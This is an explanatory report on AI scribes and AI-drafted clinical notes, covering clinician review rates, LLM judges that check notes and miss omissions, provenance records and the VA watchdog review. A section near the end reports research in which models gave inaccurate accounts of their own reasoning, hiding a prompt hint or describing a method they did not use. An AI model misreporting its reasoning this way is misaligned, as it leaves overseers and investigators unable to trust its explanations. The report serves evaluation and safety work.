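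A doctor who reads a summary of an unfamiliar chart has no memory to compare it with. For example, the pneumonia patient's team stopped a blood-pressure tablet on the third day. If the doctor who signs her discharge summary joined the ward on the fifth day, a draft that leaves out the change may seem sensible. The doctor would have to open the earlier notes to find the omission, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. The family doctor who receives the summary may not be able to open those notes.

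The reviewers in both planted-error experiments had never met the patients, so their detection rates may understate how many errors a doctor would catch in a scribe's note of their own visit. The rates are probably a better guide for chart summaries, though a reviewer with time to read the whole chart could catch more. A hospital that uses a model for both tasks should measure how well its staff catch errors in each.

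### How much doctors edit

Most AI-drafted text goes into the record unchanged. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* tested a scribe at the University of California, Davis, without disclosing its vendor or model. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in each note, and made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% between physicians, so two patients at the same clinic might have got very different levels of review.

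Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, found a similar spread at another Californian health system, which used Abridge. They counted everyday and medical terms in drafts and signed notes from 34,726 encounters. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to compare, 175 edited moderately, 28 edited heavily and four showed no measured change in any section. The method can't detect every edit, because correcting a dose or adding the word "no" might not change the count of terms.

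Light editing could mean that the draft was good or that the doctor barely read it. Heavy editing is also hard to interpret, because doctors often rewrite a correct draft to suit their own style. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some doctors use only the sections they consider reliable.

Doctors might become complacent as they get used to a scribe and edit its notes less. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, studied 1,868 physicians with access to Abridge. Physicians accepted about 83% of the AI-generated text without changes in the notes they kept. Compared with a physician's first month of access, this share was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve.

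Aslim and colleagues interpret this increase as learning. Physicians also recorded longer conversations over time, which may have given the scribe more information. But less careful reading could also produce the same increase, and the study didn't count errors in signed notes. The increase is also uncertain, because the simple monthly averages stayed between about 80% and 90% throughout. Aslim and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the kinds of visits or physicians could partly explain it.

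### How many errors reach the record

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 drafts and 100 of them contain a major error. If reviewers catch half of the faulty drafts, the other 50 enter the record uncorrected. Review therefore lowers the rate of major errors from 10% of drafts to 5% of signed notes. A hospital can estimate the rate for its own signed notes by multiplying the share of drafts that are faulty by the share of faulty drafts that reviewers miss.

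| Review result applied to the 100 faulty drafts | Caught | Still faulty when signed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors editing message replies | 33 | 67 |
| Oncology specialists checking discharge summaries | 48 | 52 |
| Human review of speech-recognition notes | 88 | 12 |

The last row uses the earlier figures from *For the record* (63.6% before review and 7.8% after). Errors in dictated text may be easier to spot, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The table treats all three results as though they applied to the same kind of document, so it gives a rough range rather than a forecast.

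A small error rate can still affect many patients. At Davis, physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts they assessed contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts from the two-month pilot would contain such an error. If ordinary review caught half of these, the pilot's 31 physicians would have let about 200 into the record. The estimate of 400 may itself be too low, because it counts only errors that physicians noticed when they were looking for them.

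Reducing the number of errors in the drafts doesn't help as much if doctors also become less careful. Suppose doctors catch 75 of 100 faulty drafts, so 25 enter the record. If a better model halves the number of faulty drafts to 50, but doctors relax and catch only half of them, 25 still enter the record.

A pharmacist, a later doctor or the patient might notice a major error before it harms someone. But later readers may also copy it into their own notes, which makes it look better supported than it is.

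### The time it takes to check

A doctor could catch many more errors by comparing every sentence with the transcript, but this would take longer than the scribe saves. A saving of 16 minutes over an eight-hour day with 24 visits comes to 40 seconds per visit. That saving already accounts for the review doctors currently do, so any extra checking reduces it.

Reading only the draft is quick. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each, assuming a speed of about 240 words a minute. The transcript is much longer. A 15-minute conversation at 150 words a minute produces 2,250 words, which would take more than nine minutes to read. Reading the transcripts of two such visits would therefore use up the 16 minutes saved in a day. Even a 30-second search for drugs and allergies after each visit would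 take 12 of those minutes.

Editing already takes a good deal of time. Clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to *For the record*. In the emergency departments that Kashiouris and colleagues studied, clinicians spent about as long editing AI-assisted notes as conventional ones, but that measure left out the time spent writing or dictating the first version of a conventional note. AI assistance may therefore still have saved time overall.

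Drafts may not save time on short texts. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 portal messages and tested drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Llama, Qwen and the medically tuned Aloe. Editing a draft can take a doctor longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. Adapting the AI to how each doctor communicates could improve accuracy by 33% and reduce editing by 26%, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

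A hospital might still want a scribe that saves no time, because it lets doctors look at the patient instead of the screen. But if managers expect doctors to use any time saved to see more patients, that time is no longer available for careful review. In Aslim and colleagues' study, physicians saw five or six more patients per month after becoming eligible for the scribe.

### Ways to make review more effective

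Highlighting uncertain passages could direct a doctor's attention to the sentences most likely to be wrong. Software can also link each sentence to its source, which makes a suspicious statement faster to check. But a score based on the model's word probabilities measures how likely the wording is, so a fabrication that sounds typical may not be highlighted. Doctors might also read unmarked sentences less carefully, and highlighting can't show them information missing from the note.

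**Required confirmation** suits information that is dangerous to get wrong and easy to list. Missing or wrong details about allergies and medication were the largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes. The software could block signing until the doctor has entered the patient's allergies and any drugs they started, changed or stopped. For the pneumonia patient, an empty box labelled "stopped medicines and reasons" might prompt the doctor to look for the missing tablet. If the model had already filled in the box, it would be easier for the doctor to approve it without checking. The list needs to be short, because doctors may stop reading a long form that appears at every visit.

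Patients can check their own notes, since they were at the visit and often know better than anyone which drugs they take. When Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, saw her doctor about a change in her voice, the practice was using an AI scribe, and she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards. But patients usually see the note only after the doctor has signed it, and they may not understand the medical terms. Patients who speak the clinic's language less well may be more likely to have errors in their notes and less able to find them.

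Doctors can also prevent some errors during the visit. Li repeats important details back to the patient, and Ogunyemi has heard of doctors who spell out drug names or say both the brand and generic names. This gives the speech recogniser another chance to get the word right, though the language model could still leave it out of the note.

The Davis team recommends monitoring what share of notes doctors edit heavily and what share they leave unedited. A sudden rise in unedited notes could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them closely. To find out which, the hospital would need to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings.

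## Can a second model check the first one's work?

A second model can check much of the content of a note, but it often fails to detect omissions. This is a serious weakness because several audits of AI scribes found more omissions than any other kind of error.

### How an LLM judge works

The simplest LLM judge receives one prompt containing the source (a transcript or chart), the draft note and an instruction such as "list anything in this note that the transcript doesn't support". It returns a verdict, a score or a list of problems. The software can show the problems to the clinician, send the draft back for rewriting or store the score for a monthly report.

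Hospitals and vendors want LLM judges because people don't have time to check every note. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took about 10 minutes to grade each summary of a patient's records, while OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds. The model's scores also agreed closely with the physicians' (0.82, where 1 is perfect). But the scores measured overall quality, so a judge could match a physician's score and still miss a wrong dose.

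### Checking what a note says

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a more elaborate checker for summaries of hospital stays. It works in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model used off the shelf, splits the summary into short statements.
2. The software splits the patient's other notes into facts in the same way, then retrieves up to 50 that are relevant to each statement.
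3. The same model compares each statement with the retrieved facts, marks it as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a ventilator. According to the nursing notes, the ventilator was for a procedure, so the checker marked the statement as not supported.

The team tested the checker against clinicians' verdicts on the same statements. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 13,070 statements, which come from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by Llama. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority verdict counted. The checker agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC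 From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

This comparison favours the checker because the researchers compared it with the clinicians' combined verdict, which removes many individual slips, but compared the clinicians with one another. High agreement can also hide missed errors. If clinicians judge 90 of 100 statements to be supported, a checker that approved all 100 would agree with them 90% of the time but miss all 10 unsupported statements.

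The clinicians themselves agreed less often about errors. In an earlier version of the study, their agreement was 31% to 34% on statements that at least one of them had marked as not supported. Some of that drop is inevitable, because selecting statements this way also selects for disagreement.

The checker did worse on summaries doctors had written, agreeing with the clinicians on about 79% of statements even when the only question was whether the record supported them. The doctors had used information that wasn't in the available notes, such as conversations at the bedside. A hospital should therefore run this kind of checker before the clinician edits the draft, because afterwards it may flag the clinician's correct additions. The Stanford study tested summaries from only one model and one dataset, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*.

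Other judges have done much worse at finding fabrications. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) tested two small off-the-shelf judges, Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small 24B. Experts had found nine hallucinations in another Qwen model's summaries of 30 patient records, and each judge identified only two. These judges graded a whole summary at once, while the Stanford checker examined one statement at a time. They were also much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so the study can't show whether the method or the model caused the poor results.

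Larger models can check a text well without first splitting it into statements. In the oncology experiment described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly all the errors planted in complex discharge summaries.

### Testing judges on omissions

The Stanford checker starts from statements in the draft, so it can't detect missing information. Fox and colleagues tested whether other judges could, using notes with information known to be missing. They couldn't use doctors' own notes as complete examples, because all 98 they checked differed from their transcripts in at least one material way.

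The team instead had models list the important facts in each transcript and repair the notes to include them. The team then made flawed copies of the repaired notes, each with a single error, giving 500 pairs. In 298 pairs, the flawed copy left out a fact that the repaired note contained, and in the other 202 it had added or altered content. As in the team's audit of three scribes, none of the consultations involved a real patient.

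Even creating an omission was difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed the team's checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices:

- whether the prompt asked only if the transcript supported the note, or also if anything important was missing;
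- whether the judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10;
- whether the software asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

All eight designs used the same off-the-shelf GPT-family model, without extended reasoning. The first measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

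A hospital has no clean copy of each note to compare with, so the team also measured how often each judge flagged a note when shown it alone. The table shows three of the eight designs. A false alarm is a flag on a clean note.

| What the prompt asked for | Pairs: added or altered content | Pairs: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
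| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judge in the middle row caught the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the clean notes. None of the eight designs could reliably separate notes with omissions from clean ones at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less.

Fox and colleagues got somewhat better results when they ran two of the designs on a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between omissions and other errors remained, but one design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the clean ones. Part of the improvement may come from Gemini's minimal reasoning, which the team couldn't switch off.

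### Why a missing fact is hard to find

When a note contains the wrong drug, a judge can compare the drug's name with the transcript. An omission leaves no words in the note to compare, so the judge has to work out everything the note should contain and then notice what is missing.

Fu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness outside medicine. They link it to attention, which a language model uses to relate pieces of text to one another, because a gap contains no text to attend to. When they inserted markers where they had deleted text, the models recovered much of the lost performance. A hospital can't use that fix because it would already have to know where the gaps were.

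Changing the prompt helped only a little. One of the judges Fox and colleagues tested came from their own company's product, and its prompt included an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. The team also tried software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but under the same limits on reasoning, the gains disappeared on new consultations.

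More reasoning helped some judges. On a smaller set of pairs, it raised one design's score for detecting omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But it improved the detection of added and altered content by more, so the gap between omissions and these other errors grew.

Fox and colleagues cite a study of mental-health chatbot replies, by Hussain and colleagues (2026), with results opposite to this pattern. That study scored judges with F1, which depends on how common each kind of error is, so the results may not conflict.

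### Checking the note fact by fact

A judge can avoid the open question by listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

The researchers used a single prompt to have the model list the facts, check them and score the note from 0 to 10. The prompt-rewriting software had produced these instructions, but they worked well only after the researchers allowed extended reasoning. They ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10. This caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

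Splitting the check into separate steps gives more control than a single prompt. First, a model lists the facts the note should contain, without seeing the note. Another step removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the rest by importance. A model then looks in the note for each remaining fact, about 38 per note, and the software flags the note if a critical one is missing. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. It costs about 45 cents per note, compared with 5 cents for the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact. A doctor can act on "the note doesn't record the clindamycin allergy" much faster than on a score of 9.

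The decision rule matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with omissions contained 92.9%, so a threshold on the average separated the two groups poorly.

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes and 150 have an omission, close to the rate in the companion audit of three scribes. The single prompt would catch about 55 of those 150 (36.9%) and wrongly flag about 53 of the other 850 (6.2%).

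| Result for 1,000 notes | Single prompt | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions caught | 55 | 37 |
| Notes with omissions missed | 95 | 113 |
| False alarms | 53 | 23 |
| Unflagged notes that still have an omission | 10.7% | 12.0% |

About half of the single prompt's flags would be false. An unflagged note would still have nearly an 11% chance of containing an omission, compared with 15% before the check, so doctors would have little reason to read it less carefully. Doctors would miss some omissions too. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026) that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

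Both methods did better when the missing fact was critical, catching 58.9% and 39.7% of those notes. They almost always failed when the fact was missing from its main place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught four of 57 such cases and the separate steps caught none. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

The separate steps are also weak at detecting fabrications, because adding an invented drug to a note doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. The share of facts present scored only 0.66 at distinguishing notes with added or altered content from their clean versions, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt. A hospital using the separate steps would therefore need another judge for fabrications.

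The benchmark may favour fact-by-fact methods, because the researchers also built it by listing facts. They sell evaluation tools as well. As a partial check, a physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the judge that used separate steps and the best of the eight original designs disagreed. The physician did not know which judge had given which verdict, and agreed with the separate steps on all ten notes.

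*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) provides independent support for checking specific facts. Senior physicians chose three key facts that each discharge summary had to include, and ten language models voted on whether each fact was there. The models' majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians at 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Physicians had already decided what to look for, so the task was much easier than finding an unknown omission. Needing physicians to choose the facts also makes the method better suited to a fixed set of test cases than to every note a hospital produces.

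### What happened on real scribes' notes

Fox and colleagues then tried the judges on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their companion audit. The audit had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Judge, with its original threshold | Notes with omissions flagged | Apparently clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
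| Separate steps | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

At these rates, the single prompt would catch 128 of the 150 omissions in the earlier example but raise 376 false alarms. It would flag about half of all notes.

The thresholds failed because real notes omit more facts than the benchmark notes did. The benchmark's clean notes contained nearly every listed fact, and each flawed copy had one planted omission. A commercial scribe's note often lacks several facts that its author might reasonably have left out. The audit could have missed omissions, so some of the flags on apparently clean notes were probably correct, and the true false-alarm rates may be lower.

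With a lower threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the apparently clean ones. The researchers chose this threshold using the same 261 notes, so it may do worse on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, which suggests a hospital would have to set the threshold separately for each scribe.

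### When both models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful as a check when it fails on different notes from the first. Suppose the first model drafts 100 faulty notes and an unrelated second model would miss 20 of them. If the second model is prone to the same mistake that caused half of the errors, it could miss all 50 of those and 10 of the rest, for a total of 60.

Related models are more likely to share mistakes because they may have learned from similar data. In the Stanford study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into statements and checked each statement. If it misread an abbreviation while writing, it might misread it again while checking. The 2026 version of Chung and colleagues' dataset also includes verdicts from Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek-based judges, so researchers can test whether less closely related models catch different errors.

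A judge model may also give inflated scores to models from its own family. In Vasilev and colleagues' study, the Qwen judge gave the Qwen model's summaries higher scores for relevance and completeness than the Mistral judge did. This is weak evidence of such a bias, because a judge that gave every model higher scores would produce the same difference.

Using a judge from another company may reduce these shared errors, but it can't remove weaknesses that most language models have. The GPT and Gemini judges both did poorly on omissions. A judge that isn't a language model would fail in different ways. Zeba and colleagues' fact-checking program uses fixed rules to check details such as numbers, negation and the order of events. It had an F1 score of 0.86 on 3,786 statements from summaries by their fine-tuned Llama model. But it too starts from what the summary says, so it can't find missing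 facts.

Even a judge model unrelated to the first model checks its work against the same source, so it can miss errors in that source. If speech recognition drops the "don't" from "I don't see a rash", the note and the transcript will agree, and any judge that checks the note only against the transcript will approve the error. The same happens when a chart still lists a tablet that the team has stopped.

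### What a judge's score can add to assurance

A supplier's claim that "a second model checks every note" is little evidence of safety unless the supplier also reports the second model's detection rate for each kind of error and its false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The detection rate for fabrications doesn't show how well the model finds omissions.

The share of notes that a judge flags isn't the share with errors either. In principle, a hospital can correct for the judge's mistakes:

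share of notes with an omission = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the worked example, the single prompt flags 108 of 1,000 notes, or 10.8%. The calculation (10.8 − 6.2) ÷ (36.9 − 6.2) gives the correct answer of 15%.

However, Fox and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on only 112 clean notes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1% to 12.3%. If the true rate were 3.1%, the same 108 flags would imply that 23% of notes had an omission, but if it were 10.8%, every flag could be a false alarm. The hospital would need to check many more of its own notes before it could use this calculation to support a safety claim.

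Staff can still use a judge to decide which notes to review first, but they also need to check a random sample of the unflagged notes. In the example, a careful review of 100 unflagged notes would find about 11 with omissions, which would show the hospital how much the judge was missing.

Running the same judge every month could also reveal a change in the scribe. If the share of flagged notes doubles after a software update, staff have good reason to investigate, even if they don't know the exact error rate. This works only if the judge's model, prompt and threshold stay the same, because changing any of them could cause the same jump.

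## Can anyone trace afterwards what the model wrote?

Suppose the doctor who signs the pneumonia patient's discharge summary doesn't notice that it fails to mention that her blood-pressure tablet was stopped. Her family doctor renews the prescription, her kidneys fail and the hospital investigates. The investigator wants to know which words came from the model, what sources it used, which prompt and model version produced the draft, and who changed the draft. The signed summary doesn't show any of this, so the hospital needs a record that does, known as provenance.

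| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which words did the model write? | The draft exactly as the model produced it, stored beside the signed version |
| What did the model receive? | The documents, transcript or recording in its input, in the versions current at the time |
| What were its instructions? | The full prompt, including any part the vendor hides from users, and the model's settings |
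| Which model was it? | The supplier, the exact version, the date and the time |
| What did other software do? | How the system selected or split documents, and any automatic rewriting afterwards |
| Who changed the draft? | Each edit, with the editor's name and the time |
| Where did the text go next? | Later notes and letters that reused it |

*Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends a similar list for software that extracts facts from biomedical documents. It advises recording the document's version separately from the software's, because either can change without the other. In a hospital, someone might correct a progress note a day after the model processed it.

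With these records, the investigator could tell whether the day-three note never reached the model, the model received the note but left out the tablet, or the doctor deleted the model's sentence about the tablet. The hospital would fix each problem differently.

### The Veterans Affairs case

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) let clinicians use general chat tools for patient records without a formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a January memo from the department's independent watchdog, warned of a potential risk to patients. The department's health service had authorised two tools for use with patient information: VA GPT, which VA built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff could copy a tool's output into a patient's record. The officials who introduced the tools for clinical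 use hadn't coordinated with the health service's National Center for Patient Safety. The memo doesn't name the underlying models or mention fine-tuning.

In the full review, published in June, VA OIG reported that VA couldn't measure how much clinicians used the tools for patient care. The inspectors did find an app where staff had shared 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting notes and 17 for summarising care. These prompts show what some staff wanted the tools to do, but not how many records contain AI-written text. Some outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff used the tools. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a post on a small blog, that figure probably comes from adding the active users of two online discussion sites.

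VA also had no way to identify AI-written records afterwards. The inspectors searched its patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools were harmless, because the system had no category for AI and a manager might report a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note simply as a medication error. The safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet." In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to its list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision.

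VA treated its purpose-built ambient scribe much more strictly than its chat tools. It classed the scribe as "high-impact" AI, which required testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. It didn't class the chat tools this way, although most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job to the scribe. Even the scribe's safeguards, as the inspectors list them, don't include a label on the text itself.

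VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the output. One said the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight". Federal policy gave this some support. In an April 2025 memo, the White House told agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that hold back innovation. After the January warning, a VA official said that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make care decisions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*.

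VA OIG called the search-engine analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as a visit note drafted from a transcript. The inspectors also noted that the same White House memo requires precautions in proportion to the risk. The analogy is especially poor for tracing errors, because a search result shows its source's address and a paragraph pasted from a chat window may not.

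The health service agreed with two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the other, which was to define permitted clinical uses, oversight responsibilities and ways to reduce risk. It set April 2027 as the target for all three. Its plans include testing before use, monitoring, penalties for misuse and a way to track AI-related incidents in the safety reporting system. It also plans "transparency mechanisms" but does not say whether these will label AI-written text. Bureaucracy Times reports that the under secretary who signed the response has since resigned and that VA's chief AI officer had announced his departure before the review came out.

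VA is expanding its medical AI scribe after successful pilots and wants a department-wide contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026).

### Running the prompt again

If the hospital didn't save the model's draft, an investigator might try to recreate it by giving the same model the same input, but this often produces different wording.

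One reason is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the draft has reached "the blood-pressure tablet was" and only two words can come next. At a temperature of 1, "stopped" has a 60% chance and "continued" 40%. At 0.5 the chances are about 69% and 31%, and at 0 the software always picks "stopped".

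Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same output. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that other users' requests can affect the calculation, because a server processes many requests together. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the draft then continues from that token.

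*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested whether two models on local hardware gave the same text when a request was repeated. When the server handled one request at a time at a temperature of 0, each test gave the same text 20 times out of 20. With other traffic on the server, four of 12 tests gave more than one version. A hospital that has the model's weights and the exact input could therefore rerun the request on an idle server and get a repeatable answer, but that answer might not match the draft the doctor saw if the server was busy at the time.

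Cloud services give the investigator less control. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting when the researchers used it through Amazon's cloud. The service also did not let them set the random seed, the starting number for a program's random choices.

Drafts generated from the same prompt often have much the same meaning, so rerunning the prompt can still show whether a model tends to make a particular mistake. But an investigator needs the original draft to check whether it contained "null" before "demyelination".

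The investigator also has to use the same route to the model as the original user. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' health questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through ChatGPT and through OpenAI's programming interface, three times each. Answers from the same named model differed systematically between the two routes in length, formatting and how often they included requests for more information. The medical content differed less. OpenAI doesn't publish all of ChatGPT's settings, so an outsider can't fully recreate them. The study used consumer questions rather than patient records, but the same problem could arise when a clinician types a prompt into a chat window and an auditor later tests it through the programming interface.

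### Models that change without notice

A model's name may also refer to different models at different times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model suppliers disclose. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A supplier can also change the hidden prompt, a safety filter or the rules for choosing which model handles a request without changing the model's name.

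All nine suppliers offered some kind of version label, but only five documented versions that customers could lock. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. Seven of the suppliers also ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed the exact model version the chatbot was using. A clinician who pastes a chart into a general chat tool may therefore be unable to record the model version.

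Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to models at 189 access points run by ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They treated a sudden, lasting shift in these probabilities as a suspected change. They found 37, or about 0.86 per access point per year. Two occurred on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the team monitored only four access points, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 access points.

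The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and some of the changes might make no noticeable difference to a clinical note. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them said it made changes regularly. An investigator who finds errors clustering after a certain date may therefore be unable to find out what changed.

### Missing recordings and copied text

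Even if a model is perfectly stable, its output can't be fully traced if the hospital has deleted the input. Scribe vendors vary in how long they keep audio, transcripts and notes, according to research cited in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*. Without the audio, an investigator can't tell whether a patient said "Cetraben" clearly. The Australian urologist whose letter mentioned psychedelic mushrooms never found out how the claim got there, though a recording might have helped explain it.

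Prompts can also be lost. If a doctor types "summarise this, keep it short" and closes the window, nobody else may know that the doctor asked for a short summary. The VA's prompt-sharing app shows how varied prompts can be, but it contains only those that staff chose to share.

Sentences that clinicians have copied from note to note are the hardest to trace. A "drafted with AI" label may be attached to the first note, so it can get lost when a doctor pastes one paragraph into a referral letter. Detection software is a poor substitute for the label because style alone can't establish how someone produced a document. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that human prose can resemble a model's output, and that people can edit AI text until it resembles human writing.

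Another language model may later read what the first one wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when a model summarises a record that already contains AI-written text. They used off-the-shelf open models and records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, which predates AI-written notes. One model rephrased a passage from a note, then wrote a second version that also mentioned an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, summarised the hospital stay from each version of the record.

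The added diagnosis carried over into 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16.1% when it rarely does. Five other models had rates between 2.5% and 31.2%. Summaries that included the diagnosis almost always kept it as a possibility instead of stating it as fact. Overall quality scores didn't reveal the problem, so a hospital that monitors only those scores could miss it.

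One of the researchers, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 carried over, and the clinician thought five of them would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small and the researchers planted the errors, so the study can't show how often this happens in hospitals. But it does show that one model can use another model's guess as a source. An investigator who starts from the second summary will find a note that supports it, and may not check further.

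### The model's own explanation

An investigator could ask the model why it left out the tablet, and it would probably give a fluent answer. But the model generates that answer the same way it generated the note, without looking up a log of its earlier calculations. In a new chat, it might not even have the original draft.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers studied the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with other calculations. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

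Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers have warned that this kind of test can exaggerate the problem.

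Models' written reasoning on medical questions has shown a similar weakness. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) changed clinically important details in questions. In about 73% of cases, the model's reasoning didn't reflect the change and its answer stayed the same. Consistent answers don't rule out this weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that a model can answer consistently and still make up its reasoning afterwards.

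Saved reasoning can still be useful. If it mentions another patient's cardiology letter, the investigator has good reason to check for that letter in the input log, which is better evidence of what the model received. Barez and colleagues also support using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats it as sufficient evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Keeping records from the start

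Most of these obstacles are easier to overcome if the system saves evidence while the model is writing.

Provenance tags can attach a source and an author to each passage. The PROV-O standard describes provenance in terms of things, activities and those responsible for them. For a discharge summary, these could be the draft, generating or editing it, and the software or doctor involved. Tagging individual sentences is more useful than tagging the whole note, because a doctor may keep half of a draft and rewrite the rest. But every system that receives the text has to preserve the tags, and pasting into a plain text box can remove them. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a provenance record since it was signed, but not that the record was complete or correct at that point.

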